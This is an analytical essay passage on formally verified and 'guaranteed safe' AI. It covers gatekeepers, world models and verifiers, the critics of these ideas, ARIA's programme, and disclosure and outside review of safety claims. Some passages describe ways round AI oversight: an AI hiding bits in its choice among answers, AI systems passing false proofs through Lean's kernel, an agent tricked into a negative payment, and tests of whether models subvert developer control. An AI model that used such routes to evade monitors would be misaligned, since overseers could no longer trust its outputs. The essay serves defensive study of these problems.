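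For networks that control machines, researchers increasingly look for a *certificate*, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easier to check. Maurer's number 2U − I + 99, which fell at every step of a sorting program and could not fall forever, was a simple certificate. For a power grid, a certificate could be a quantity that keeps falling as the grid returns to a stable state. An AI system can learn a candidate certificate, and a small trusted program can check it. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British government research programme, Ammann calls this approach promising because a direct proof about a network running a grid may be out of reach.

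Aviation regulators are still working out what evidence to accept for neural networks. DO-178C and DO-333 do not fit these networks, whose weights come from training. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency opened a consultation on proposed rules for trustworthy AI in November 2025. SAE and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have been drafting a joint process for machine learning, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. In its guidance, the agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a network will operate and to show that the training data represent those conditions and that the network behaves stably throughout them. A proof like the one for ACAS Xu could help show stability, but it would be one piece of evidence among many.

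### Programs that come with a proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed avoiding the need to verify a huge neural network by deploying ordinary programs instead. Neural networks would discover useful methods, and AI systems would then rewrite those methods as programs with proofs. They expected that the powerful systems people eventually trust would generally not be neural networks, because the inside of a language model looks too messy to verify.

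In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk from December 2023, Max Tegmark gave a small example in which he and a colleague trained a network to add binary numbers. An automatic tool extracted the network's method as a Python program, and they then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly. Addition was an easy choice because everyone agrees on what a correct sum is. Tegmark and Omohundro mention translation as something networks do better than any program people know how to write, but nobody has a formal specification of a good translation.

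In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) called the approach "vericoding". A person writes the specification, an AI system writes the program and the proof, and a small checker accepts or rejects the proof. In his group's tests, AI systems succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean. On the easier task of proving that existing code met its specification, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year.

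Progress since then has been fast. Tegmark said that his group was working on Signal, which would become the "first ever formally verified messaging app". The Signal Shot project also targets Signal, as do the Google DeepMind proofs completed in 2026. Those proofs cover important protocols in Signal's library but not the app's screen, its contact list or the phone it runs on, so no one has proved enough to call the whole app formally verified.

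As proofs become easier to produce, more depends on the specification. Ammann writes that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and her programme is funding tools to help people examine them. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, gave another reason for optimism in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), saying that a proof checker is harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of tests because the system has to satisfy the checker for every case. That is right as long as the specification is good and the checker works, but two checkers accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture the following summer.

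Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but does not think it can replace work on the safety of AI systems. He argues that competition will keep people using neural networks wherever these outperform explicit programs. He also argues that a tool can easily become an agent, since somebody can repeatedly ask it for the best next action and carry out each answer automatically. Ammann answered this and other criticisms in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Steve Omohundro added a long comment, in which he accepted that tools can easily become agents and argued that this is why society needs infrastructure that even a hostile AI system cannot subvert.

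The two sides are closest on computer security. In the same discussion, Hatfield-Dodds said that better security "would be great" but was not really a plan for AI safety. Another commenter replied that a laboratory with a well-behaved AI system is in trouble if a hostile state can steal it. Verified software would help prevent such theft, even if no one proves what the AI system itself will do.

Omohundro also blames the 1979 article by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis for setting computer science back by decades. This probably overstates the article's influence, since Ontario Hydro, the British defence industry and the makers of secure operating systems all had other reasons for avoiding proofs, mainly the cost.

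### "The only path to controllable AGI"

Tegmark and Omohundro also made a much larger claim in their paper's subtitle, "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, an AI system about as capable as people at most tasks). Their central argument is that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. Finding a proof may take enormous intelligence, but a program of about 300 lines can check it.

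They imagine checks at every point where an AI system could do damage. Suppose terrorists want to use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it, and spread it with drones. The design program would produce only things that were "provably safe for humans". The DNA synthesis machine and the drones would also need proofs before they could operate, and the computer chips would run only certified programs. Tamper-resistant hardware would make breaking these rules physically impossible rather than merely illegal.

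The argument about false theorems depends on the checker and on what the theorem states. In 2026 AI systems got false theorems past Lean's kernel, though small verified kernels make that much less likely. A bigger problem is that a system can provably meet its specification and still be unsafe. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They also say that the code protecting American nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000 for 15 years. A launch system with that code could satisfy their specification, because 00000000 would be a valid credential.

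They compare their proposal to drug regulation, in which a company has to "prove" to experts that a medicine is safe. But drug companies do that with clinical trials, which give statistical evidence about a sample of patients. Tegmark said in his 2023 talk that by "provable" he meant harm would be "impossible according to the laws of physics", not the weak sense of persuading a judge. Drug regulators have never required proof that harm is physically impossible.

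### World model, specification and verifier

In May 2024 seventeen researchers published a broader and more careful proposal. They included Tegmark, Omohundro, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who had worked on Reluplex. *Provably Safe AI*, by Goldhaber and Omohundro, describes the 2023 proposal as one strategy within this larger family of approaches.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing cannot give enough confidence in a powerful AI system. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. Even a long test without failures is weak evidence. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, they write, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. By the formula for failure-free tests, a car that averages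 one failure per million miles would still have a 37 percent chance of covering that distance without one.

Their alternative has three parts. Suppose an AI system controls the heating in a chemical plant:

1. The *world model* describes mathematically how the plant responds to each setting.
2. The *safety specification* says which results are acceptable, for example that the temperature must stay below 50 degrees.
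3. The *verifier* checks whether, according to the model, the AI system's proposed settings satisfy the specification.

A "gatekeeper" passes the settings on only if the check succeeds. Nobody has to understand how the AI system chose them. While the plant runs, a monitor compares its behavior with the model, and if the two don't match, a simpler backup controller takes over.

Each part can be more or less rigorous, so Dalrymple and colleagues grade them separately. These are some of the levels:

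| Part | Near the bottom | In the middle | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model, 0 to 5 | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect, fully audited by experts | 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification, 0 to 7 | 1: people judge by intuition | 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every situation |
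| Verifier, 0 to 10 | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a sound bound on the chance of failure, with a proof that people can read |

The separate grades are useful because a level-10 proof about a level-1 model may show very little about the world. The word "guaranteed" is less exact. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, but their definition of a guaranteed safe system also allows estimates that become correct only in the limit of unlimited computing. Ammann, one of the seventeen, concedes that such an estimate, which most people would not call a guarantee, cannot be trusted at any given moment, since the search may not yet have found an important way the system could fail.

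### A one-in-a-million bound and a one percent doubt

Even a perfect proof leaves the chance that the world model is wrong. Harm can happen either when the model is wrong or when it is right, so

P(harm) = P(model wrong) × P(harm if wrong) + P(model right) × P(harm if right).

No probability is more than 1, which gives a simple upper limit:

P(harm) ≤ P(model wrong) + P(harm if right).

Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of harm is at most one in a million if the model is right, and the engineers think there is a 1 percent chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. The total chance of harm is then at most 0.01 + 0.000001 = 0.010001, or about 1 percent. Tightening the proven limit to one in a billion would leave the total at about 1 percent, while halving the chance that the model is wrong would lower it to about 0.5 percent.

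This limit is pessimistic, because a wrong model does not always lead to harm. If the monitor and backup controller prevented harm in 99 out of 100 cases where the model was wrong, the total would be about one in 10,000, which is still a hundred times the figure in the proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues make a related calculation in a footnote. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a system proved safe for n steps has a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ of staying safe. If ε is one in a million and the system takes one step a second, this lower bound falls to 37 percent after a million steps, or less than 12 days.

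They correctly conclude that a guarantee can account for doubts about the model, but ε must come from outside the proof. Engineers who try to estimate it from tests face the same limits that Butler and Finelli found with aircraft software.

### Can the model be good enough?

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* attacks the proposals on this point. Dickson writes, in a passage that Ammann quotes, that any proofs will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Hatfield-Dodds says that the framework moves the problem without solving it, since somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the effort working out directly what could go wrong.

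Ammann replies that a model can be safe to rely on without being precise. To keep the plant's temperature below 50 degrees, engineers need a model whose range of possible temperatures always includes the real one, not an exact prediction. For the same reason, Ammann rejects Dickson's claim that the method needs complete data about the starting state of the world. Ammann adds that all approaches to AI safety depend on assumptions, which are at least written down in this one.

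These are good replies to the demand for precision. But the claim that the real plant's temperature always stays in the range still needs evidence. The ranges can also become too wide to be useful. If x is known only to lie between 0 and 1, the simplest method of calculating with ranges puts x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. Over thousands of steps, a model that uses ranges may allow almost any outcome, and then no useful action passes the check. Hatfield-Dodds calls the idea that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible".

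Ammann's example of a good simplified model is the simulation used to train Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which imitated the rubber on the bat with three extra springs. The robot beat all the beginners it played and about half the intermediate players, but lost to all the advanced ones. Ammann acknowledges that nobody had proved a limit on the simulation's error, so the example shows that a rough model can be useful but does not provide a guarantee.

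Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of monitoring the system while it runs, but says this would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. I think he is wrong, because the guarantee depends on the model and a monitor can detect that the model has failed, though it has to do so before the harm is done.

### The DNA synthesis machine

Both critics used the example of a DNA machine that operates only with a proof of safety. Dickson argued that predicting whether a new virus will harm people would require simulating a whole human body in detail. Hatfield-Dodds said such a machine would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

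Omohundro and Ammann replied quite differently. Omohundro wrote that a board of experts would keep a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would provably refuse everything else. He said that he and Tegmark had never proposed a system that decides which sequences are safe. Engineers could plausibly build a machine that follows a list, but it would do much less than the design program described in the 2023 paper, which would itself reject anything not provably safe for humans. With a list, the board makes the biological judgment, and the proof shows only that the machine follows the list.

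Ammann defended a version of the harder task. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one could check whether any of its proteins, paired with any protein on the surface of human cells, would let the virus in. This could be done without simulating a body. The check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann admitted that it is too hard at present. It would also miss harms that don't involve infecting people, such as a famine caused by a virus that destroyed wheat.

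The critics had read the 2023 paper correctly, and the replies defend better proposals than the one the critics attacked. The 2024 paper gives a narrow version of the example, machines that provably cannot make "certain pathogens". In a passage that Dickson quotes, it also proposes a broad version, which is to prove that the risk from any given sequence stays below a set limit.

### Other objections, and how much work would remain

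Critics and advocates disagreed about several practical questions too:

| Objection | Reply | What the reply leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can reason about the weights of a large network (Hatfield-Dodds) | Ammann and Omohundro largely agree. The verifier would check the AI system's proposals, not its weights | Somebody has to specify what makes a proposal safe |
| The guarantees would last only a short time (Dickson) | That is enough if a backup controller can always take over in time | Some actions, such as releasing a virus, have no backup |
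| An AI system could hide messages in its answers | Prove that only one answer is correct, so that the system can only give it or refuse | Many tasks have more than one good answer, and a free choice among 1,024 can carry ten bits |
| Nobody can tell whether the proof is about the machine in front of them (Dickson) | Use cryptographic identification and tamper-resistant hardware | Ammann's 2026 plan still lists this as a problem that needs more work |
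| AI will help with modelling too late (Dickson) | AI systems already help people to write formal models | Progress has been much clearer for software than for biology or society |

Ammann also conceded that the method has a limited scope. It suits fields that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains, but not chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. It is meant to contain a powerful AI system and extract useful work from it, not to give the system good intentions. Ammann added that it does not promise "100% safety".

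This answers Dickson's complaint that advocates promise a failure rate of zero, at least for the 2024 framework. The complaint is fair about the 2023 paper and Tegmark's talk. In a sharper version, Hatfield-Dodds wrote that advocates talk about closed and well-understood fields when asked whether the method is feasible, but about the dangers of general AI when asked why it matters. Another commenter asked what share of economically valuable work the method could cover. In his answer to critics, Ammann gave no figure but said that many narrow applications could add up to wide coverage.

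Hatfield-Dodds had declined an offer to co-author the 2024 paper. He called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A defender thought this unfair, because less than a year had passed and no one had promised major results by then. Hatfield-Dodds also offered to bet that nobody would make a mechanical lock with a formal proof that it cannot be picked, and one of the paper's co-authors wanted to accept. Under the terms they discussed, Hatfield-Dodds would win if nobody had made at least three copies of such a lock by the end of 2026. A lock is a good test because it is far simpler than a power grid, but attackers can still attack it in ways its designers never thought of.

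### ARIA changes course

The largest test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched in 2024 at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It was supposed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. In April 2025 the University of Oxford (2025) announced that nine teams would develop "quantitative safety guarantees" for uses in infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing.

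In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the next stage of its machine-learning work, just before applications closed. Dalrymple said ordinary commercial models were improving so quickly that they would soon have most of the abilities he had planned to fund. The programme moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. It later also cancelled the second round of projects on physical systems and concentrated on cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

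According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, one reason for the second change was that an assumption in the original plan, that dangerous AI might not become openly available, had turned out to be false. A gatekeeper protects people only from the AI systems behind it, so even a perfect one does little to reduce the danger if anyone can get an equally powerful model without one. Ammann's plan of May 2026 accordingly says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will try to make society more resilient instead.

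By December 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, including work on code on millions of Android devices and on ways of containing AI agents. ARIA's essay *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* had asked whether proofs made with AI were ready for industrial software, and said that teams would work in eight-week sprints to find out. One team from the earlier projects interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is working with companies on applications.

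The programme has not yet demonstrated what it first promised, an advanced AI system running something important with a proved limit on harm. It runs until the end of 2027 and still aims to extend its methods to physical systems. For now, it has moved from proving that AI will behave safely to using AI to prove that software is secure. That seems sensible, because the evidence for verified software is much stronger. The new plan is also more explicit about its assumptions. Tegmark and Omohundro had written that people could check proofs without having to trust the AI system that wrote them. Because AI systems now also help to write the models and specifications, Ammann lists as an open question how much the work still depends on those systems being reliable and steerable.

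### Who used the strongest words

The wording has varied a good deal over three years:

| Date | Source | Wording | What existed at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Tegmark and Omohundro's paper | "the only path to controllable AGI" | A proposal and a list of problems to solve |
| December 2023 | Tegmark's talk | "impossible according to the laws of physics" | A proof about a program that adds numbers |
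| May 2024 | Dalrymple and colleagues' paper | "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" | A framework, with examples of how to apply it |
| April 2025 | University of Oxford's announcement | "quantitative safety guarantees" | New grants |
| May 2026 | Ammann's plan for ARIA | "credible proof points" | Tools under construction |

The boldest claims that AI systems can be proved safe came from researchers, before there was anything to sell, whereas VIPER's came from the companies selling it. ARIA, which funds the work, has become more cautious as the work has gone on. The press has also been restrained. Quanta Magazine ran the headline "Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed" in 2016, but it headed its feature on the mathematics behind ARIA's programme with a question, "Can the most abstract math make the world a better place?"

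Accounts of DARPA's helicopter project also vary in how much they claim. Kathleen Fisher, who managed it and now runs ARIA, was cautious in her short summary, but she also co-wrote a 2017 paper whose title refers to using formal methods "to eliminate exploitable bugs". Ammann went slightly further in his reply to critics, saying the project showed that it was feasible to eliminate "all exploitable bugs". The 2026 plan's claim that the verified parts withstood sustained attack is closer to the evidence. Some supporters of "guaranteed safe AI" object to the name itself. One researcher in the field called it a misnomer if the method is really one imperfect layer of protection among several.

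No leading AI laboratory appears to call any of its deployed models provably safe. They base their safety claims on tests, monitoring and, increasingly, safety cases. The proofs that Google DeepMind and Anthropic announced in 2026 were about Signal's code, theorems and proof checkers, not about how the models that wrote them would behave.

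## What a claimant should disclose, and who should review it

If an AI company advertised an agent as provably safe, no law or standard would specify exactly what to publish with the proof, but the company could learn from earlier claimants. Many of their disputes were about simple facts, such as which version of a program had been verified, and a page or two of plain description could have settled them in advance. NASA's panel on SIFT spent much of its two days finding out such facts.

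### Ten things to disclose

After comparing libcrux with Amazon's library, Kobeissi proposed practices for closing the gap between what developers claim and what they have verified, including documenting the boundary of verification and running proofs automatically. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) proposes a "Verification Contract" for software written by AI agents. The contract lists what must be demonstrated before release. A person approves it before any code exists, so the agent cannot adjust the claims to fit what it builds. A report then gives the result for each requirement, including what the reviewers did not verify.

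The table combines these proposals with existing practice:

| What to disclose | A case that shows why | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The exact property | London proved true things about Naur's program, which still lost the last word | Established for certified products |
| The version of the system | SRI verified a different version of the SIFT program from the one on the machine | Established for certified products |
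| The model and its assumptions | Bentley's proof assumed integers of unlimited size | DO-333 requires it, but only for the regulator to see |
| The verification boundary | libcrux's faulty ARM code was outside the proof | Kobeissi's proposal; some projects already do it |
| The trusted base | The worst bug in lean-zip was in Lean's runtime | Voluntary, as with seL4 |
| The checker and axioms | An extra axiom allowed a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | Good practice among Lean users |
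| How to rerun the proof | libcrux's build instructions accepted some theorems unchecked | Good practice among Lean users; also Kobeissi's proposal |
| Who reviewed the specification | libcrux's rounding constant was wrong for about 18 months | Proposal |
| Known gaps | VIPER's brochure did not mention that the proof was unfinished | Sion and April's proposal |
| What would void the claim | Windows 2000's certificate assumed that every connected computer followed the same security rules | Proposal |

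Readers can check some of this themselves. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and the Lean Language Reference names three standard ones that a reader can expect to see there. An unfinished proof adds another, called sorryAx. If a proof trusts compiled code, separate checkers cannot confirm it, because they have no access to the compiler. Buzzard's four questions cover most of what a reader needs to know about a theorem in pure mathematics. A safety claim calls for more questions because it is about a system that somebody will run.

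### Rewriting "our agent is provably safe"

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that pays a business's suppliers, and advertises it with the words "our agent is provably safe". The agent is a large language model, and nobody has proved anything about it. But it cannot send money directly. It sends requests to a small program, the gateway, which alone has the password for the bank account:

```
for each request:
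    if the payee is on the approved list
       and amount > 0
       and amount <= limit - spent:
           spent = spent + amount
           send the payment
    otherwise:
           refuse
```

The limit is £10,000, and the gateway resets `spent` to 0 at midnight, so `spent` starts each day below the limit. The gateway accepts a payment only if `amount ≤ limit − spent`. It follows that `spent + amount ≤ limit`, which proves that `spent` is still within the limit after the payment. The subtraction cannot overflow, because its result is always between 0 and the limit.

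However, "spent never exceeds the limit" is the wrong property to prove. Suppose the programmer left out the condition that the amount must be positive, and somebody tricks the agent into requesting a payment of −£9,000. The bank ignores it, but spent falls to −£9,000, so the gateway will now accept a payment of £10,000 − (−£9,000) = £19,000. After that payment, spent is exactly £10,000, so the theorem is still true, but £19,000 has left the account. The property should be about the money that leaves the account. The proof would then fail until the programmer restored the missing condition.

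The company could publish this statement:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Property | On any calendar day, the gateway sends payments of at most £10,000 in total, all to payees on the approved list |
| Version | Gateway 2.3, with a cryptographic fingerprint of the program file |
| Model and assumptions | Only one copy of the gateway is running; its clock is right; the bank treats two payments with the same number as one |
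| Verification boundary | The proof covers the code that accepts or refuses requests. It does not cover the agent, the network code or the page where staff edit the approved list |
| Trusted base | Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime; the operating system; the processor |
| Checker and axioms | Lean's official kernel and one independent checker; the three standard axioms only |
| How to rerun the proof | Download the source code and run one command, which takes four minutes on a laptop |
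| Specification review | Two named engineers from a customer's auditor, who had no part in writing it |
| Known gaps | The agent can pay an approved supplier for a false invoice, and nothing here stops it leaking data |
| What would void the claim | Giving the agent the bank password, running a second copy of the gateway, or installing another version |

The assumption about payment numbers comes from a problem Sion and April use as an example. A payment request times out, the software tries again, and the customer pays twice, but the gateway would have counted only one payment. A second copy of the gateway would be just as bad, since each copy would allow £10,000.

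The advertisement could now read "Gateway 2.3 provably limits payments to £10,000 a calendar day, under published assumptions." This is less striking than the original, but customers can use it. A careful customer would notice that the agent could spend £10,000 just before midnight and another £10,000 just after, and might ask for a limit over any 24 hours instead. An outsider could refute the claim by finding a series of requests that makes the gateway send more than £10,000 in a calendar day.

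### Safety cases and the Nimrod Review

The rewritten claim leaves out the word "safe" because whether the agent is safe enough for a business depends on more than the gateway. A safety case would put the proof in a larger argument, whose main claim might be that the agent cannot cost the customer more than £20,000 before somebody notices. That claim depends on the gateway enforcing its limit, which has been proved. It also depends on the agent having no other route to the bank, which engineers could check by inspecting the network and trying to break in, and on staff reading the bank statement every day, which office records could show. If staff read it only once a month, the customer could lose about £300,000 even if the gateway always enforced its limit.

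A badly made safety case can be worse than none. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger of leaking fuel reaching a very hot pipe. The people responsible had treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed that the Nimrod, after 30 years of flying, was "safe anyway".

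The review found that BAE had presented the work to the Ministry of Defence as finished without disclosing that it had left more than 40 percent of the hazards open and more than 30 percent unclassified. QinetiQ, the defence company serving as independent adviser, supported the sign-off without having read BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave recommended calling such documents "risk cases" and keeping them short, so that the people who fly and maintain an aircraft would use them.

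OpenAI has begun writing safety cases too, and says that its outside assessors' work complements them. One assessor, Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, had called in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) for reviews that try to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will test at OpenAI:

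- training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control;
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Stating the claims separately makes their connections easier to see. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a record with no attempts is good evidence only if the monitors would have detected one.

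### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

The Nimrod's safety case had a reviewer who was independent on paper. Sion and April, adapting an engineering standard, ask three things about a reviewer of AI-written software: whether it works without seeing the builder's reasoning, whether the builder can configure or stop it, and whether it gains if the builder succeeds. The usual arrangements differ mainly on the last two:

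| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Readers choose themselves, usually unpaid | Whatever the claimant publishes | Unrestricted |
| Paid laboratory | The vendor chooses and pays; a government body may supervise | Confidential code and documents | Usually a summary |
| Regulator's examiners | The regulator chooses; taxpayers or licence fees pay | Whatever they require | Often very little |
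| Panel of experts | Usually the customer or funder | Documents, and answers from the claimant | Up to whoever set up the panel |
| Rewards for breaking the system | Anyone may try; the claimant pays for successes | A copy of the system or a test account | Under the claimant's rules, often after a repair |

Open publication suits the gateway, whose code is short and contains no secrets. But nobody has to read what a company publishes, and Bentley's binary search was in print for about twenty years before its bug became widely known. Laboratories must read the evidence, but under the Common Criteria the vendor hires them and writes the security target. Regulators' examiners have the strongest position because they can refuse a licence. They can also keep asking questions, as Richard Taylor did at Darlington, though outsiders may never see the answers. A panel is useful for a single disputed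 claim but expensive to keep together.

A reward attracts the people most likely to find a flaw only if it is large enough. Suppose an expert would need a month to attack the gateway, the month is worth £15,000, and the chance of success is 5 percent. The attempt is worthwhile only if the reward is above £300,000, because 0.05 × 300,000 = 15,000. If the company offers £1,000 and nobody claims it, customers learn very little about whether the gateway has flaws.

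The gateway's seller could publish its code, have a named reviewer check the specification and offer a substantial reward, and would not need a regulator. A company making a claim about a large model would have a harder time. It is unlikely to publish the weights, so someone would have to examine them on its premises.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have both let outside evaluators do this since the summer. A proof about secret weights would need reviewers on similar terms, although these evaluators are not checking proofs.

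Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment and office space. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier exercise in which the participating companies had to approve any non-public information before METR could disclose it.

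On 5 November METR published a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. It took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

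The access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts that outsiders could not have found. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a figure above two described as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. VIPER's designers had also been more careful in the body of a paper than in its abstract, but anyone could read both. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

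Outsiders still have to take METR's word for much of this. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to supply the missing evidence. In a letter dated 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is reasonable for access but not for power, because a bank cannot remove its examiners.

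OpenAI's terms are narrower. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations, METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its pilot in unusual detail. OpenAI approves each Transluce employee who takes part and covers the computing costs, but pays Transluce nothing. The staff have six weeks and will see some of OpenAI's safety case documents. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce will also report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it says the access is not "employee-like".

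Apollo has six people for four months. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

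By 4 December the dispute had intensified. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding. The public knows this only because Apollo had negotiated the right to describe its working conditions, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential. Any company that names an outside reviewer in a disclosure statement should also publish the reviewer's terms.

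### What the law requires

These arrangements are voluntary, but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has imposed legal requirements since January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe the kind of information they removed and explain why.

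The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks, report serious incidents and keep technical documents for the regulator. A voluntary code of practice adds a safety framework and a report on each model. The regulator receives these, but the public may get only summaries. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices match the Californian law and the European code. It covers models released to the public and, in some cases, models used only inside the company that might get round human oversight.

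Neither law requires a company to list a proof's assumptions or explain how to rerun it. The seller of the payment agent would probably be too small for the Californian rules to apply. OpenAI has backed two more Californian bills, which it says deal with independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors.

### Objections to disclosure

Companies have good reasons to keep weights secret, but they can identify a file of weights without revealing it by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. Reviewers can then confirm that they examined the file the company named. Customers still have to trust the reviewers, and they need some assurance that the company is running the same file.

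Publishing known gaps might also help attackers. Security researchers usually give a company time to repair a flaw before they describe it, and Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days. OpenAI wants similar treatment from its assessors, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Such a delay is reasonable if it has a fixed end.

Writing the statement takes little work, even for a small developer, because anyone who has finished a proof should already know what it assumes. Independent review is more expensive, although AI may make some of it cheap. Sion and April planted 46 faults in three programs and compared tests written by the AI agent that had built each program with tests written by an AI verifier starting afresh. The verifier's tests caught more of the faults but sometimes required behaviour that the specification did not. Using a verifier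 from another company did not increase the number caught. This was a small experiment about testing, and an AI verifier cannot decide what a customer wants from a specification.

The Nimrod's safety case is the best argument against checklists. A company could fill in all ten items and still tell its customers nothing, for instance by writing "industry-standard hardware" under assumptions and "none" under known gaps. An entry is useful only if someone could disprove it if it were false. Sion and April refuse to combine the results into a single trust score, because no evidence shows how to weigh a proof against a set of tests.

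Some proofs and specifications are too large for anyone to read in full. A kernel can check the proof, but the Signal proofs still depend on about 26,000 lines people have to trust. Reviewers could read a sample. If ten sections of a 200-section specification each contain a mistake and a reviewer reads 20 sections at random, the chance of missing every mistake is about 34 percent. If only one section is wrong, the chance rises to 90 percent. Sampling is therefore a reasonable check for careless work, but it is likely to miss a single serious mistake. Breaking the program on purpose and confirming that the proof then fails, as Google DeepMind did with old versions of Signal, is a better test for the faults reviewers think to try.

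### Correcting a claim

Software companies already routinely correct mistakes by publishing an advisory that names the affected versions and explains what could go wrong. If a company sold the product with a proof, it should also state in the advisory whether the theorem was false, the specification was wrong, an assumption had failed or the fault was in unproved code. This is still a proposal, as is a rule that a company should withdraw a claim everywhere it published it, including in advertisements.

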